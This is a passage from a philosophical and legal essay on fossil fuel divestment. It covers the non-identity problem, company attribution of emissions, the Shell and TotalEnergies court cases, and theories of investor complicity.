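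Moellendorf's objection, like Ridley's, is to stopping too quickly, and a 2°C target would also rule out the industry's plans. The principle also protects poor people in future generations, whom warming will hurt. His concern is most useful for deciding how fast companies should cut production and which countries should be allowed to stop last.

Lenferna replies that renewable energy can increasingly provide the same benefits as fossil fuels with less pollution and often at lower cost. He argues that people have a duty to avoid "grave, widespread, unnecessary harm", and whether the harm from fossil fuels is unnecessary depends on whether people can get those benefits in a less harmful way. He concedes that the industry gives millions of people jobs, energy and income, and that some towns built around it will suffer losses that no one can fully compensate.

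One study he cites estimated that meeting the 1.5°C target would slow the growth of the world economy by a few tenths of a percentage point a year, before counting the benefits of less warming and cleaner air. An economy that grows by 2.7% a year instead of 3% is about 8% smaller after 30 years, though it has still more than doubled. Whether the poor lose out depends on who bears that cost. Lenferna cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which had high confidence in 2018 that redistribution could shield poor people for a small fraction of the investment that 1.5°C requires. Moellendorf's worry would still apply wherever governments didn't carry out that redistribution.

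The availability of substitutes also depends on what the fuel is used for. Lenferna notes that a typical 42-gallon barrel of oil yields about 19 gallons of petrol, 11 of diesel and 4 of jet fuel. Electric cars can replace much of the petrol, but airlines have no comparable substitute for jet fuel. About 1.5% of petroleum becomes raw material for plastics, drugs and other products, and companies could keep supplying it for those uses without any of it being burned. An oil company can therefore reasonably call some of its sales indispensable, but not all of them.

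People can need fuel without needing a particular company's fuel. A hospital needs diesel for its generator, but it doesn't need diesel from a new Arctic field when the fields already open hold enough for essential uses. The company could point out that oil trades on a world market, so an extra barrel sold in Rotterdam slightly lowers the price for a bus operator in Dar es Salaam. But it lowers the price for every other buyer too, which makes it an inefficient way to help the bus operator. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Lenferna quotes, argues that global poverty has other causes and quite possibly much better remedies than cheap fossil energy. Lenferna adds that Peabody advertised coal as the answer to energy poverty without contributing to any effort to relieve it.

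The objection from benefits therefore gives companies a good reason to keep existing fields running for a time, especially for people and uses with no alternative, but a much weaker reason to open fields that will still be producing in the 2050s.

### Why the university rejected the test

The president replied in March 2016. Gertler (2016), in *Beyond Divestment*, praised the committee's work but declined to adopt its test. He told the university's investment managers to consider environmental, social and governance factors, usually shortened to ESG, when they assessed companies in every sector. He gave several reasons:

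- Fossil fuel companies produced only a quarter of Canada's greenhouse gas emissions. The rest came from transport, housing, manufacturing and other activities.
- The university held its pension and endowment money in trust, so it had to serve the long-term financial interests of the beneficiaries. Climate risk mattered because it could affect returns.
- It would be impractical and expensive for the university to invent its own definitions and criteria when other firms already sold ratings of companies' ESG practices.
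- A shareholder can press a company to change. With about $6.5 billion the university was too small to do this alone, but it could join other investors.

Little money was at stake. The university had no direct holdings in any of the seven named companies, and Gertler expected a proper ESG assessment to rule out such companies anyway.

Gertler's figure of one quarter is misleading as an argument about producers. It counts the exhaust from a car in Toronto under transport, although an oil company sold the petrol, and it leaves out Canadian oil that people burn abroad. It is a fair measure of the emissions from producing fuel, but most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning it. But Gertler was right that a test for producers alone leaves out companies that burn a lot of fuel and could burn less.

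Nine of the ten former committee members answered Gertler in The Varsity, the university's student newspaper. They agreed that his approach might amount to "de facto divestment", but they objected to his reasons for it. In their view, any divestment must protect the university's finances, but the reason to divest is that taking part in social injury is wrong. They asked what the university would do if an ESG analysis found these companies no riskier than the alternatives, in which case Gertler's approach would allow it to buy their shares.

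This is the disagreement between Anna and Ben, the two trustees who would sell the same coal shares for different reasons. Gertler's case was mainly financial and practical, so it barely addressed the committee's moral principle. His practical point was stronger, since one university would struggle to assess hundreds of companies every year. In October 2021, Gertler announced that the university would divest from fossil fuel companies after all.

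### Tests based on spending and targets

Other investors have since taken on much of the assessment. In 2017 a group of them, including the Church of England's investment bodies, launched the Transition Pathway Initiative with researchers at the London School of Economics. The initiative grades how well a company's management deals with climate change. It also calculates the company's emissions per unit of energy sold, including those from customers burning the fuel, and uses the company's targets to project that figure. The researchers then compare the projection with the path the whole sector would have to follow to meet a given temperature limit.

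This is another way of dividing the budget, because it asks every oil company to reach about the same emissions per unit of energy by the same date. The loophole is that a company can cut its emissions per unit without selling less oil. For example, a company that sells 100 units of energy from oil and then adds 50 from solar power has cut its emissions per unit by a third. The result also depends on the company keeping its promises.

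The Church of England used these assessments after years of pressing oil companies as a shareholder. In June 2023 the Church Commissioners, who manage its endowment, concluded that none of the big oil companies they had assessed was in line with the Paris Agreement, and excluded 11 of them, including BP, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies. They said they would exclude all other oil and gas producers by the end of the year unless the companies were genuinely in line with 1.5°C.

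The German environmental group Urgewald publishes a list closer to the rule against new fields, the Global Oil and Gas Exit List. The list records what each company spends on exploration and how much oil and gas it is preparing to extract from new projects. In the 2023 edition, 96% of the roughly 700 producers listed were exploring for or developing new fields. The Toronto committee had expected to separate a few egregious companies from the rest, but investors and campaigners who applied stricter tests company by company ended up close to the blanket divestment that the committee had called unprincipled.

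Investors should be wary of targets because companies can drop them. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, and in 2023 it reduced the promised cut to 25%. In February 2025 it gave up the target, raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year, and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. Equinor, Norway's state-controlled oil company, halved its planned investment in renewables the same month. Shell had already weakened its 2030 target for emissions per unit of energy in 2024 and dropped its target for 2035. An investor who relied on BP's 2020 promise would have judged the company far too favorably. Spending is better evidence, because a company that has paid for a new field has a strong financial reason to use it.

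### Can the company change, and will it?

A company's business model is incompatible with the limit when the company has a plan that would break the limit and is unable or unwilling to give it up. The second condition affects whether an investor should sell. Kemp and colleagues drew on 11 anonymous interviews with people involved in investor campaigns to work out how to judge whether a company meets that condition.

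In the divestment argument, a company's ability to stop a harmful activity depends on how central that activity is to its business. Many arms manufacturers could give up nuclear weapons and still have plenty to sell. A power company can replace its coal plants with wind farms, because its customers don't need their electricity to come from coal. The largest oil companies would find it harder to change, since their expertise, equipment and assets are all for finding and extracting hydrocarbons.

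Kemp and colleagues judge a company's willingness to change by the share of its capital spending, research budget and acquisitions that is moving it away from the harmful activity, and also by its past behaviour. When they wrote, none of the oil and gas majors was on track, by these measures, to change its business.

Shareholder pressure makes more sense than selling if a company is both able and willing to change. A shareholder can vote, propose resolutions and question the directors, but loses these powers by selling, perhaps to someone who supports the company's current plans. If the company is unable or unwilling to change, the vote is worth much less. Kemp and colleagues suggest continuing the pressure only if it can reasonably be expected to work within about five to ten years, or sooner for an urgent threat. Investors can also combine the two approaches. Legal & General, a British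 financial company, warned companies two years in advance that it would sell its shares in them if they didn't meet its standards.

The record of shareholder pressure on fossil fuel producers is not encouraging. The Toronto committee cited a 2012 study which found that extractive companies were less likely than others to act on climate change after shareholders proposed it. Gertler gave a more hopeful example from 2016, when the Canadian oil company Suncor advised its shareholders to support a resolution for regular reports on how its strategy fitted a low-carbon future. But a company can publish such reports without producing less oil.

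Kemp and colleagues probably make too much of the majors' inability to change. An oil company may be badly equipped to make solar panels, but it needs no new expertise to stop exploring, let its existing wells run down and pay the proceeds to its shareholders. Oil companies usually don't do this because their managers and most of their shareholders want the company to last. The case for selling shares in the majors therefore depends mostly on their unwillingness to change, and BP's retreat is strong evidence of that unwillingness.

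A company that is already shrinking may be compatible with the 2°C budget even if it never becomes a clean energy company. Suppose it has stopped looking for oil, is selling what remains in its old wells, and spends nothing on renewables. Judged by its spending, it looks as bad as any of the majors. But if its plan fits within the budget, it has no incompatible plan to give up.

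## Who is harmed, and who does the harm?

The first premise of the divestment argument is that emissions beyond the limit gravely harm people, many of them not yet born. But decisions about energy affect who will be born, which makes it hard to explain how a policy can harm people who would never have existed without it. A separate difficulty is that the companies extract and sell the fuel, but their customers emit most of the carbon dioxide by burning it.

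### Why a harmful policy may leave nobody worse off

In the ordinary sense, someone harms you by making you worse off than you would otherwise have been. If a factory poisons a river and a fisherman falls ill, he can complain that he would have been healthy without the factory. Campaigners make the same charge against fossil fuel companies, arguing that people a century from now will lose homes, harvests and sometimes their lives because of fuel sold today. Those people had no say in the sale and got little of the benefit.

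The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why the charge of harming future people is hard to sustain over long periods. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. Any large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they start families, and therefore which people are born. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would exist even if nobody had invented the railway or the car.

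Suppose a country has to choose between two energy policies. Under Expansion, it opens new coal mines and oil fields, and its people are somewhat richer for the next 50 years. Under Phase-out, it closes its existing ones and builds wind farms. Expansion draws workers to the mining towns, where they marry people they would not have met under Phase-out, and cheap fuel changes when other couples can afford a child. After a few generations, the country is populated by entirely different people than it would have been under Phase-out.

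In 2150, under Expansion, a woman called Maya lives on the coast. Floods destroy her home twice and a heatwave kills her at 55, but she has had friends, work she liked and two children, and she was glad to be alive. Maya never exists under Phase-out. Instead, a man called Jonas lives in the same town, which does not flood, and he dies at 80.

Expansion certainly looks worse, but it is hard to find anyone it has harmed:

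1. A policy harms a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without Expansion, Maya would never have existed.
3. Her life was worth living, so Expansion did not make her worse off.
4. The same is true of everyone else alive in 2150.
5. Expansion therefore harmed none of them, and a policy that harms nobody wrongs nobody.

This is the non-identity problem. Few people believe the conclusion, and Parfit did not, but the philosopher David Boonin defends it in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014). An oil company could defend itself by pointing out that the people of 2150 will owe their existence to its oil. Philosophers have answered by rejecting step 1, by denying that an act needs a victim to be wrong, or by pointing to people whom step 2 does not cover.

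### Can someone whose life is worth living still complain?

The political theorist Simon Caney argues in *Climate Change, Human Rights and Moral Thresholds* (2010) that warming threatens human rights to life, health and subsistence. Each of these rights sets a minimum standard. If other people's actions kill someone, they have violated her right to life, and nobody has to compare her life with another she might have led to establish this. The philosopher Henry Shue similarly argues that people today already know what people in 2150 will need, such as food, water and a safe place to live, and can respect their rights to those things without knowing who they will be.

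The second point is not enough on its own. If someone buries a bomb that explodes under a school 120 years later, they clearly wrong the children it kills, whoever those children are. But Expansion differs from the bomb because it brought Maya into existence.

A case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1982) is closer to hers. A couple who had not planned to have a child agree to conceive one and sell it into slavery. The child's life is hard but still worth living, and the child would otherwise never have existed. Most people think the couple wrong the child anyway. If most people are right, one person can wrong another in a way that step 1 leaves out.

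Parfit objected that people like Maya might waive the right. She is glad to be alive, so she may not wish that the country had respected her right by choosing Phase-out. Perhaps some people in 2150 will feel that way, but nobody can ask them in advance. Someone can also be glad to be alive without giving up a claim against the people who flooded her house, just as a slave can enjoy life on the whole without consenting to slavery. Another objection is that nobody could have honoured Maya's right, since the only way to protect her was for her not to exist. But the country could have chosen a policy that violated no such rights, so it could have met its duty.

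Under this reply, people in the distant future have a complaint of their own, but only about harm that pushes them below the minimum. If warming leaves the people of 2150 comfortable but poorer than Jonas's generation would have been, nobody has violated their rights. Matt Ridley, who expects warming of about 2°C to be far from catastrophic, could accept everything Caney says about rights and still deny that the industry's plans will violate many of them. The reply therefore suits a premise about grave harm, as long as the harm is in fact grave.

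### Comparing outcomes instead of looking for a victim

Parfit suggested that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. If the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Jonas would have had a longer and safer life than Maya, so Expansion is the worse policy.

Parfit supported this with a case about two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and cure it. In the second, doctors test women who are about to conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months so that they conceive a healthy child. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. The first benefits particular children who would otherwise have had the disability, while the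 second benefits no particular child, because the women who wait have different children from those they would have had otherwise. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, which would mean that it makes no moral difference whether the worse outcome has a victim.

That seems right about the programmes, but it means Maya has no complaint. The philosopher and economist John Broome accepts this in *Climate Matters* (2012). He argues that emissions do an injustice to people who are alive or soon will be, while damage in the more distant future matters because it makes the world worse.

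The case against the companies is stronger if Expansion violates rights, because cheaper fuel for one group doesn't normally justify killing members of another. If Expansion is wrong only because it makes the world worse, a large enough benefit to people now could outweigh the damage, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, that the benefits do not justify the harm.

Comparing outcomes is also harder when the two policies lead to different numbers of people. Adding up everyone's wellbeing can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging wellbeing avoids this but has other odd results, and Parfit never found a principle that handled every case. We can still judge that a flooded town of 10,000 is worse than a dry one without a complete theory of population.

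### Victims who are already alive

The non-identity problem doesn't arise for anyone already conceived when a company makes its decision. An oil company that approves a new field in 2026 can't affect who was born in 2016. In *The Acceleration of Global Warming as Crime Against Humanity*, Torcello bases his case for divestment on harm to such people. He writes that warming will kill or displace millions of people alive today, most of them among the world's poorest, even if governments keep to the Paris targets.

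The warming also arrives soon enough to affect them. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2014 that carbon dioxide does most of its warming within about ten years of its release. A girl who is ten in 2026 will be 34 in 2050 and 84 in 2100. If the new field produces oil from 2032 to 2060, she will live with nearly all the heat it causes. She will be worse off than if the company had left the oil in the ground, which is the same ordinary kind of complaint the fisherman has.

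People alive today will not see most of the sea level rise. Torcello expects at least three feet over the next century at the present rate of warming. He also notes that when the planet was last 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, about three million years ago, the seas were some 25 metres higher. Ice sheets take many centuries to melt that far, so counting only living victims leaves out much of the damage.

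The economist Richard Howarth (1992) proposed extending the complaint through a chain of duties from each generation to the next. Parents owe their children a decent chance in life, including the ability to give their own children the same. A generation that uses up the carbon budget therefore wrongs today's children partly by leaving them unable to protect the next generation. Because this complaint belongs to a child who is already alive, it avoids the non-identity problem, but Maya still has no complaint against people who died before she was born.

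Campaigners can combine these replies. The harm to living children is enough to make the companies' plans a wrong against particular people, and the rights reply extends this to the deaths and destitution of later centuries. Campaigners have to rely on comparing outcomes only for the milder losses of people in the far future.

### Tracing emissions to the companies that sold the fuel

Richard Heede, a geographer who runs the Climate Accountability Institute, counted emissions by who extracted the fuel, whereas governments usually count them by where people burn it. His *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014) used production records going back to 1854. He took the coal, oil and gas that each producer had sold, subtracted what went into products such as plastics, and multiplied the rest by the carbon in each fuel. He then added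 producers' own emissions from flaring, leaks and fuel use, and the carbon dioxide from making cement.

Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions from 1751 to 2010, or 914 gigatonnes (Gt), to 90 producers. Investor-owned companies accounted for 315 Gt, state-owned companies for 288 Gt, and nine governments that ran their own industries, such as the Soviet Union's, for 312 Gt. Half of the 914 Gt was emitted after 1986.

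The research group InfluenceMap now maintains the database, known as Carbon Majors. Its January 2026 update linked about half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 36 the year before. Many of the largest are state-owned. The April 2024 edition, cited in TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell*, attributes about 36.5 Gt of emissions since 1854 to Shell, or 2.1% of the global total.

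These figures show that a few organisations handle most of the carbon, but they don't settle who is to blame for the emissions. A tonne emitted by a car running on Shell fuel in Rotterdam counts towards Shell's total, the driver's and the Netherlands'. One could equally trace all emissions to carmakers and power companies. Shares of blame can add up to more than 100%, since two people who steal a safe together are both guilty of the whole theft, but shares of a bill for damages have to add up to exactly 100%. Anyone who wants Shell to pay for 2.1% of the harm therefore has to explain why the drivers and their governments should pay nothing for the same tonnes.

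### What the companies knew and what they told the public

In *Responsible for What?* (2017), Shue appeals to the duty to do no harm, which requires a firm that learns its product is dangerous in normal use to make it safe or replace it. He argues that the big fossil fuel producers have done neither since the 1960s, when they had good reason to know that their fuel was dangerous. They kept selling more of it without much reducing the harm per barrel.

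There is good evidence that oil companies knew their products could cause this harm. The historian Benjamin Franta (2018) found that the physicist Edward Teller told an audience of oil executives in 1959 that carbon dioxide from their fuel could melt the ice caps and flood coastal cities. In 1968 scientists at the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that the damage could be severe.

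Exxon then did its own research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Depending on the measure, between 63% and 83% were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade, which is about what followed.

Exxon expressed more doubt about climate change in public than it did internally. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes read 187 of the company's documents. About 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that people were warming the planet, but only 12% of its paid newspaper articles did, and 81% of those articles expressed doubt. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to persuade ordinary citizens that climate science was uncertain. ExxonMobil denies misleading people and says its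 critics have misread the record.

US states and cities have taken similar accusations to court. *Legal implications of the climate-health crisis* describes a claim by Honolulu that oil companies had known about the science since the 1950s, and one by Washington, DC, that four of them systematically misled the public about their products. No court has established these allegations at trial.

Torcello argues that funding climate denial is criminal negligence, which he defines as a failure to avoid harm that one could reasonably foresee. Those who fund it can foresee that a confused public will respond more slowly, and he thinks they are paying for that delay. Because of the scale of the harm, he calls it a crime against humanity. This is legally doubtful, since under the statute of the International Criminal Court that crime requires an attack directed against civilians. But even if the legal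 label is wrong, a company that knew about the danger and paid to hide it has done something morally worse than sell oil.

This evidence has two limits. First, the warnings weren't secret. Scientists had also told the US president about carbon dioxide by 1965, and governments went on licensing oil fields. Second, the evidence of denial mostly concerns particular American companies and their trade groups, so it has little bearing on a state firm in the Gulf or a small driller founded in 2010. Shue's argument applies to them too, because by now every producer knows the harm its fuel does.

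### Do customers and governments make the choice?

Fossil fuel companies' best defence is that other people decide how much fuel to burn. When Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell to make it cut emissions, most of the dispute was about the emissions of Shell's customers, which accountants class as scope 3. Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) puts customers' emissions at around 90% of the company's total, and quotes Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, as saying that a court ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for petrol, diesel and gas.

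Shell set out the defence in full before the Hague Court of Appeal in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024). It argued that customers decide which energy to use, how much, and from whom to buy it. Governments try to influence that demand, and Shell said it adapts its policy "in step with society". Holding it responsible for scope 3 emissions, it argued, would mean blaming it for the lawful acts of other people.

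The judges rejected this. They said that European law and international guidelines already expect companies to deal with scope 3 emissions, and that Shell had set its own scope 3 targets, which would make no sense if it had no influence over them. They also said that Shell would be answering for its own conduct, not its customers'. This last point matters most, because a shop that sells knives to a man who has said he will stab someone is to blame for the sale, even though he does the stabbing.

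Producers also shape what customers can choose. According to the Hague Court of Appeal, a field costs little to run once its owner has paid to open it, so the owner can sell the fuel cheaply, which makes it hard for cleaner energy to compete. Shell relied on this difficulty in 2014, when it reassured investors that its assets would keep their value because energy systems take decades to change.

The industry also influences what governments choose. Torcello gives the example of Robert Murray, the head of one of the largest US coal companies, who donated $300,000 for Donald Trump's first inauguration and soon afterwards sent the administration an "Action Plan". Within a year the government had moved to repeal limits on power station emissions and announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, both of which Murray had asked for. The administration might have done both anyway, but a company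 that lobbies against a rule can hardly use the absence of that rule as an excuse.

The defence does show that producers share the blame. Someone who flies to a beach for the weekend knows what the fuel does and could easily stay at home, while a nurse who drives to a night shift in a town with no buses has much less choice. Governments have the most power, because they grant the licences and could tax the carbon. But the divestment argument requires only that the company is doing wrong, even if its customers and the state are too. It would fail only if the company had no real choice, and a company that spends billions on a field could clearly choose not to.

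### How much harm can scientists trace to one company?

When McKibben wrote in 2012, nobody could say how a particular company's emissions had harmed people. Researchers can now estimate that harm, so part of the charge against fossil fuel companies concerns harm that has already happened.

The climate scientists Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much income people had lost because of heat from each company's emissions. They worked in four steps:

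1. They took each producer's emissions, including those of its customers, from the Carbon Majors data.
2. They ran a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, and again without that one producer's, to see how much cooler the world would have been.
3. They converted the difference in global temperature into a difference in the five hottest days of the year in each region.
4. They used past data on how such days affect economic growth to estimate the lost income.

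The emissions of 111 producers cost the world about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 through extreme heat alone, with a likely range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. That is very roughly 1.5% of world output in those years. Chevron's share, the largest of any investor-owned company, was between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. Tropical countries, which had emitted little, lost the most.

The top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom, which is wide for working out what the company owes but enough to show that the harm is large. Much of the uncertainty comes from the fourth step, because economists disagree about how heat affects growth and how long the effect lasts. The estimate leaves out floods, rising seas and storms, so the full damage is probably greater. It also leaves out what people gained by burning the fuel, so it can support the premise that emissions do grave harm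 but not the claim that the harm outweighed the benefits.

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) examines 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 that were listed in disaster records. It estimates how much likelier each one was in today's climate than in the climate of 1850–1900. Climate change had made the typical heatwave about 20 times likelier in the 2000s and about 200 times likelier in the 2010s. About a quarter of the 213 heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The emissions of 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

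The study also considered each producer separately, and found that any one company's emissions alone would have been enough to make between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves possible in a climate that otherwise ruled them out. These numbers can't be added together, because many companies' totals include the same heatwaves. If one small producer had never existed, nearly all of these heatwaves would still have happened, because everyone else's emissions would have warmed the planet. The disaster records also miss many heatwaves in Africa and South America, and the study measured heat rather than deaths.

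*Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* puts the annual loss from heat-related deaths across 43 countries at $111.6 billion if every life has the value that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses. The loss falls to $31.0 billion if the value is adjusted for how much people in each country would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Both figures are based on the same number of deaths, and most of the gap arises because poor people can't pay as much. That is a good reason to count the deaths themselves when asking who has been wronged.

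*Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to the future. It projects that a wide range of companies would together prevent over 4.4 million heat-related deaths if they met their announced targets, though some companies, including BP, have dropped such targets.

The non-identity problem also applies to these past losses. A farmer born in 1986 who lost his harvest to heat in 2015, for example, would probably never have existed without the oil that people burned in the 1920s, so in the ordinary sense he can complain only about emissions since his birth. But these make up about half of the emissions Heede traced up to 2010, and companies have emitted a great deal more since. For anyone over 40, most of the recent damage comes from fuel that companies sold during their lifetime, long after the industry received its first warnings.

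### What have courts accepted?

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, unanimously found that international law requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. The court said a state may break the law by failing to act on fossil fuel production and consumption, including by granting exploration licences or paying subsidies. It also said that proving one state's emissions caused a particular loss is harder than proving the cause of local pollution damage, but not impossible.

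The opinion isn't binding and concerns states, so it places no duty directly on Shell or Exxon. It matters for the divestment argument because it treats producing fossil fuels, not only burning them, as something a government can be at fault for. A company can no longer assume that a licence settles whether its project is acceptable, because the state may have been wrong to grant it.

The Dutch case against Shell deals with a company directly. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its total emissions, including those of its customers, by a net 45% between 2019 and 2030. The appeal judges overturned the order in November 2024. News reports called this a defeat for the campaigners, and it was, but the judges agreed with them on several points:

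- Protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and it affects what companies owe to other people as well as what states owe to their citizens.
- Companies that have contributed a lot to the problem and have the power to help solve it must limit their emissions, even if no statute tells them to.
- More can be expected of Shell than of most companies, because it has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over 100 years.
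- Obeying existing climate laws is not enough to meet this duty.

The campaigners lost because the judges couldn't determine what percentage cut the duty required of Shell. The 45% was a global average, and they saw no reason why it should apply to Shell. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning another firm's coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise while the world's fell. The judges then looked for a figure for the oil and gas sector. Even in the campaigners' own calculations, the experts' estimates of the necessary cut by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The court declined to choose a rule for dividing the carbon budget among companies. It saw no need for an order covering Shell's own operations, because the company had already cut those emissions by 31% since 2016 and planned to reach 50% by 2030.

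The judges also thought an order on scope 3 would achieve nothing. About two-thirds of those emissions came from oil and gas that Shell bought from other producers and resold. Shell could obey the order by giving up some of that trade, but another dealer would then sell the same fuel to the same customers. Shell's expert pointed to the 2001 bankruptcy of the energy trader Enron, which disrupted the oil market for only a few months.

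The argument that other companies would replace whatever Shell gave up is persuasive about resale but weaker about drilling. The campaigners' experts cited research which found that if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, the world would burn between 0.2 and 0.6 fewer barrels of oil for every barrel left in the ground, because other producers would replace only part of it. The judges replied that a whole country differs from one company, but they accepted that other firms can't replace lost production as easily as lost sales. They also said that Shell's planned investments in new fields "may be at odds with" its duty of care, but they didn't rule on this because nobody had asked them to.

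In *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, André Nollkaemper, a professor of international law, warns against reading the judgment to mean that companies have no duty to cut emissions. The company's own summary, Shell's *Climate Case* (2026), reports that the court recognised Shell's progress and found that an order would be ineffective, but does not mention a duty to cut emissions.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) argues that the law does provide a basis for requiring a specific percentage cut in emissions. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the court's adviser should publish an opinion in late 2026 or early 2027, and the judgment should follow in the second or third quarter of 2027. The 2024 ruling stands until then. In April 2026 Milieudefensie also announced a second case to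 stop Shell from developing new oil and gas. Shell says this case repeats arguments the appeal court dismissed, but that court did not rule on new fields.

The Dutch courts refused to hear a claim on behalf of everyone in the world, but allowed one for "current and future generations of Dutch residents". They treated future residents as a group with a shared interest, whoever its members turn out to be, so they didn't ask whether those people would exist under a different energy policy. That is close to Shue's view. It suggests that Parfit's problem need not stop a court from protecting people who are not yet born, though it doesn't solve the problem.

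A French court has since gone further on customers' emissions. On 25 June 2026, it ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). According to Milieudefensie, TotalEnergies had argued, like Shell, that it had no influence over these emissions and that an order would be ineffective, and the court rejected both arguments (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*). Milieudefensie is trying to win a similar case, so it has an interest in this account.

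Other plaintiffs want money for damage. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE because melting ice threatened to flood his house. In May 2025 a court in Hamm rejected his claim because it found the risk to his house too small, but it accepted that large emitters can in principle be liable for climate damage abroad. taz's *Tödliche Überflutungen* reports that Brazilian prosecutors are demanding about €96 million from Shell's Brazilian subsidiary over the 2024 floods, which killed nearly 200 people and drove half a million from their homes. They base the demand on Shell's 2% share of historical emissions. Unlike Lliuya, they don't have to prove that a flood is likely, because it has already happened, but they still have to show how much of it climate change caused.

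## Why would an investor share in the wrong?

A company can do wrong without its shareholders doing wrong. Someone who owns a few thousand shares in an oil company doesn't drill wells or give orders to its managers. The fifth premise of the divestment argument, that investors ought not to own, fund or profit from the industry's plan, therefore needs its own defence. Philosophers have offered several, and they disagree about what puts a shareholder at fault. The disagreement matters because selling shares usually doesn't change how much money the company has.

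### What happens when a university sells

Suppose a university owns 10,000 shares in an oil company, worth $100 each. Students persuade it to sell, and a pension fund buys the shares on the stock exchange for $1 million. The money goes from the pension fund to the university, and the company has the same cash, wells and drilling budget as the day before.

The university sold in the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares and bonds among themselves. The company received its money when it first issued the shares in the primary market, perhaps decades ago. Finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen base their case against divestment on this fact in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025). They argue that such a sale can affect the company in only two ways: the new owners may vote differently, or the share price may fall, making it more expensive for the company to raise money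 later.

Critics of divestment conclude that selling makes no difference. If they are right, some reasons for blaming an investor fail, but others do not depend on what the sale achieves.

### Grounds for blaming a shareholder

The simplest charge is that the investor helps cause the harm. In *The Morality of Divestment*, Moss (2017) separates arguments based on the duty not to cause harm from those based on a general duty to help prevent dangerous climate change. He thinks the case for divestment is strong, but that its strength depends on which argument campaigners use.

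The duty not to cause harm applies to the university only if holding the shares contributes to the harm. The university's money contributes nothing, because the company would have just as much money whoever owned the shares. Its votes connect it more closely to the harm, since shareholders elect the directors and could together stop the drilling. If the company is worth $400 billion and the university holds $1 million of its shares, the university has one vote in 400,000. It contributes very slightly to new fields if it votes for directors who plan them. But it could end that contribution by voting against those directors, so the duty doesn't clearly require it to sell.

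Torcello charges investors with complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. He relies on the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who hold that people are complicit if they knowingly contribute to another's wrongdoing, even if they don't want it to happen. According to Torcello, institutions that keep their shares contribute "in a directly financial way", and with so many lives at risk even a small contribution is damning. He is mistaken about shares bought from another investor, because that money goes to the seller and not to the company. The charge applies much better to a bank that lends to the company.

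The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are complicit in what the group does, even if the group would have managed without them. A man who joins 40 others in looting a shop is to blame even if the 40 would have emptied it anyway. On this theory, an investor can be complicit in a company's drilling even if selling the shares would change nothing, but only if the investor takes part in the drilling. A large investor who discusses strategy with the directors probably does. A university that holds the company as one of hundreds in an index fund is more like a bystander, though it receives a small share of the profits.

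An investor might also be at fault for failing to prevent harm. Torcello argues that institutions are responsible for harm they can foresee and could act to stop. Lenferna's study of coal companies, which he summarised in *Betting on Climate Failure* (2013), combined three principles: doing no harm, beneficence (doing good for others), and comparable moral importance. The last, which Peter Singer made famous, holds that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. Beneficence and Singer's principle give the university a reason to sell only if selling prevents some harm. Otherwise, under these two principles, the university should spend its effort on something that works. Lenferna argues against the objection that divestment is ineffective, and Torcello says that institutions which cannot change the companies alone can prompt a larger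 movement.

Godoy (2017), in *Sharing Responsibility for Divesting from Fossil Fuels*, starts from the movement instead of the single investor. He adapts the political philosopher Iris Young's account of sweatshops. Inspectors can shut a factory and police can arrest a brutal manager, but shoppers still want cheap clothes and brands still want high profits, so another factory opens. Young concludes that everyone who takes part in the system shares a responsibility to change it, and can meet that responsibility only by acting with others. How much she asks of people depends on four things, which Godoy applies to universities:

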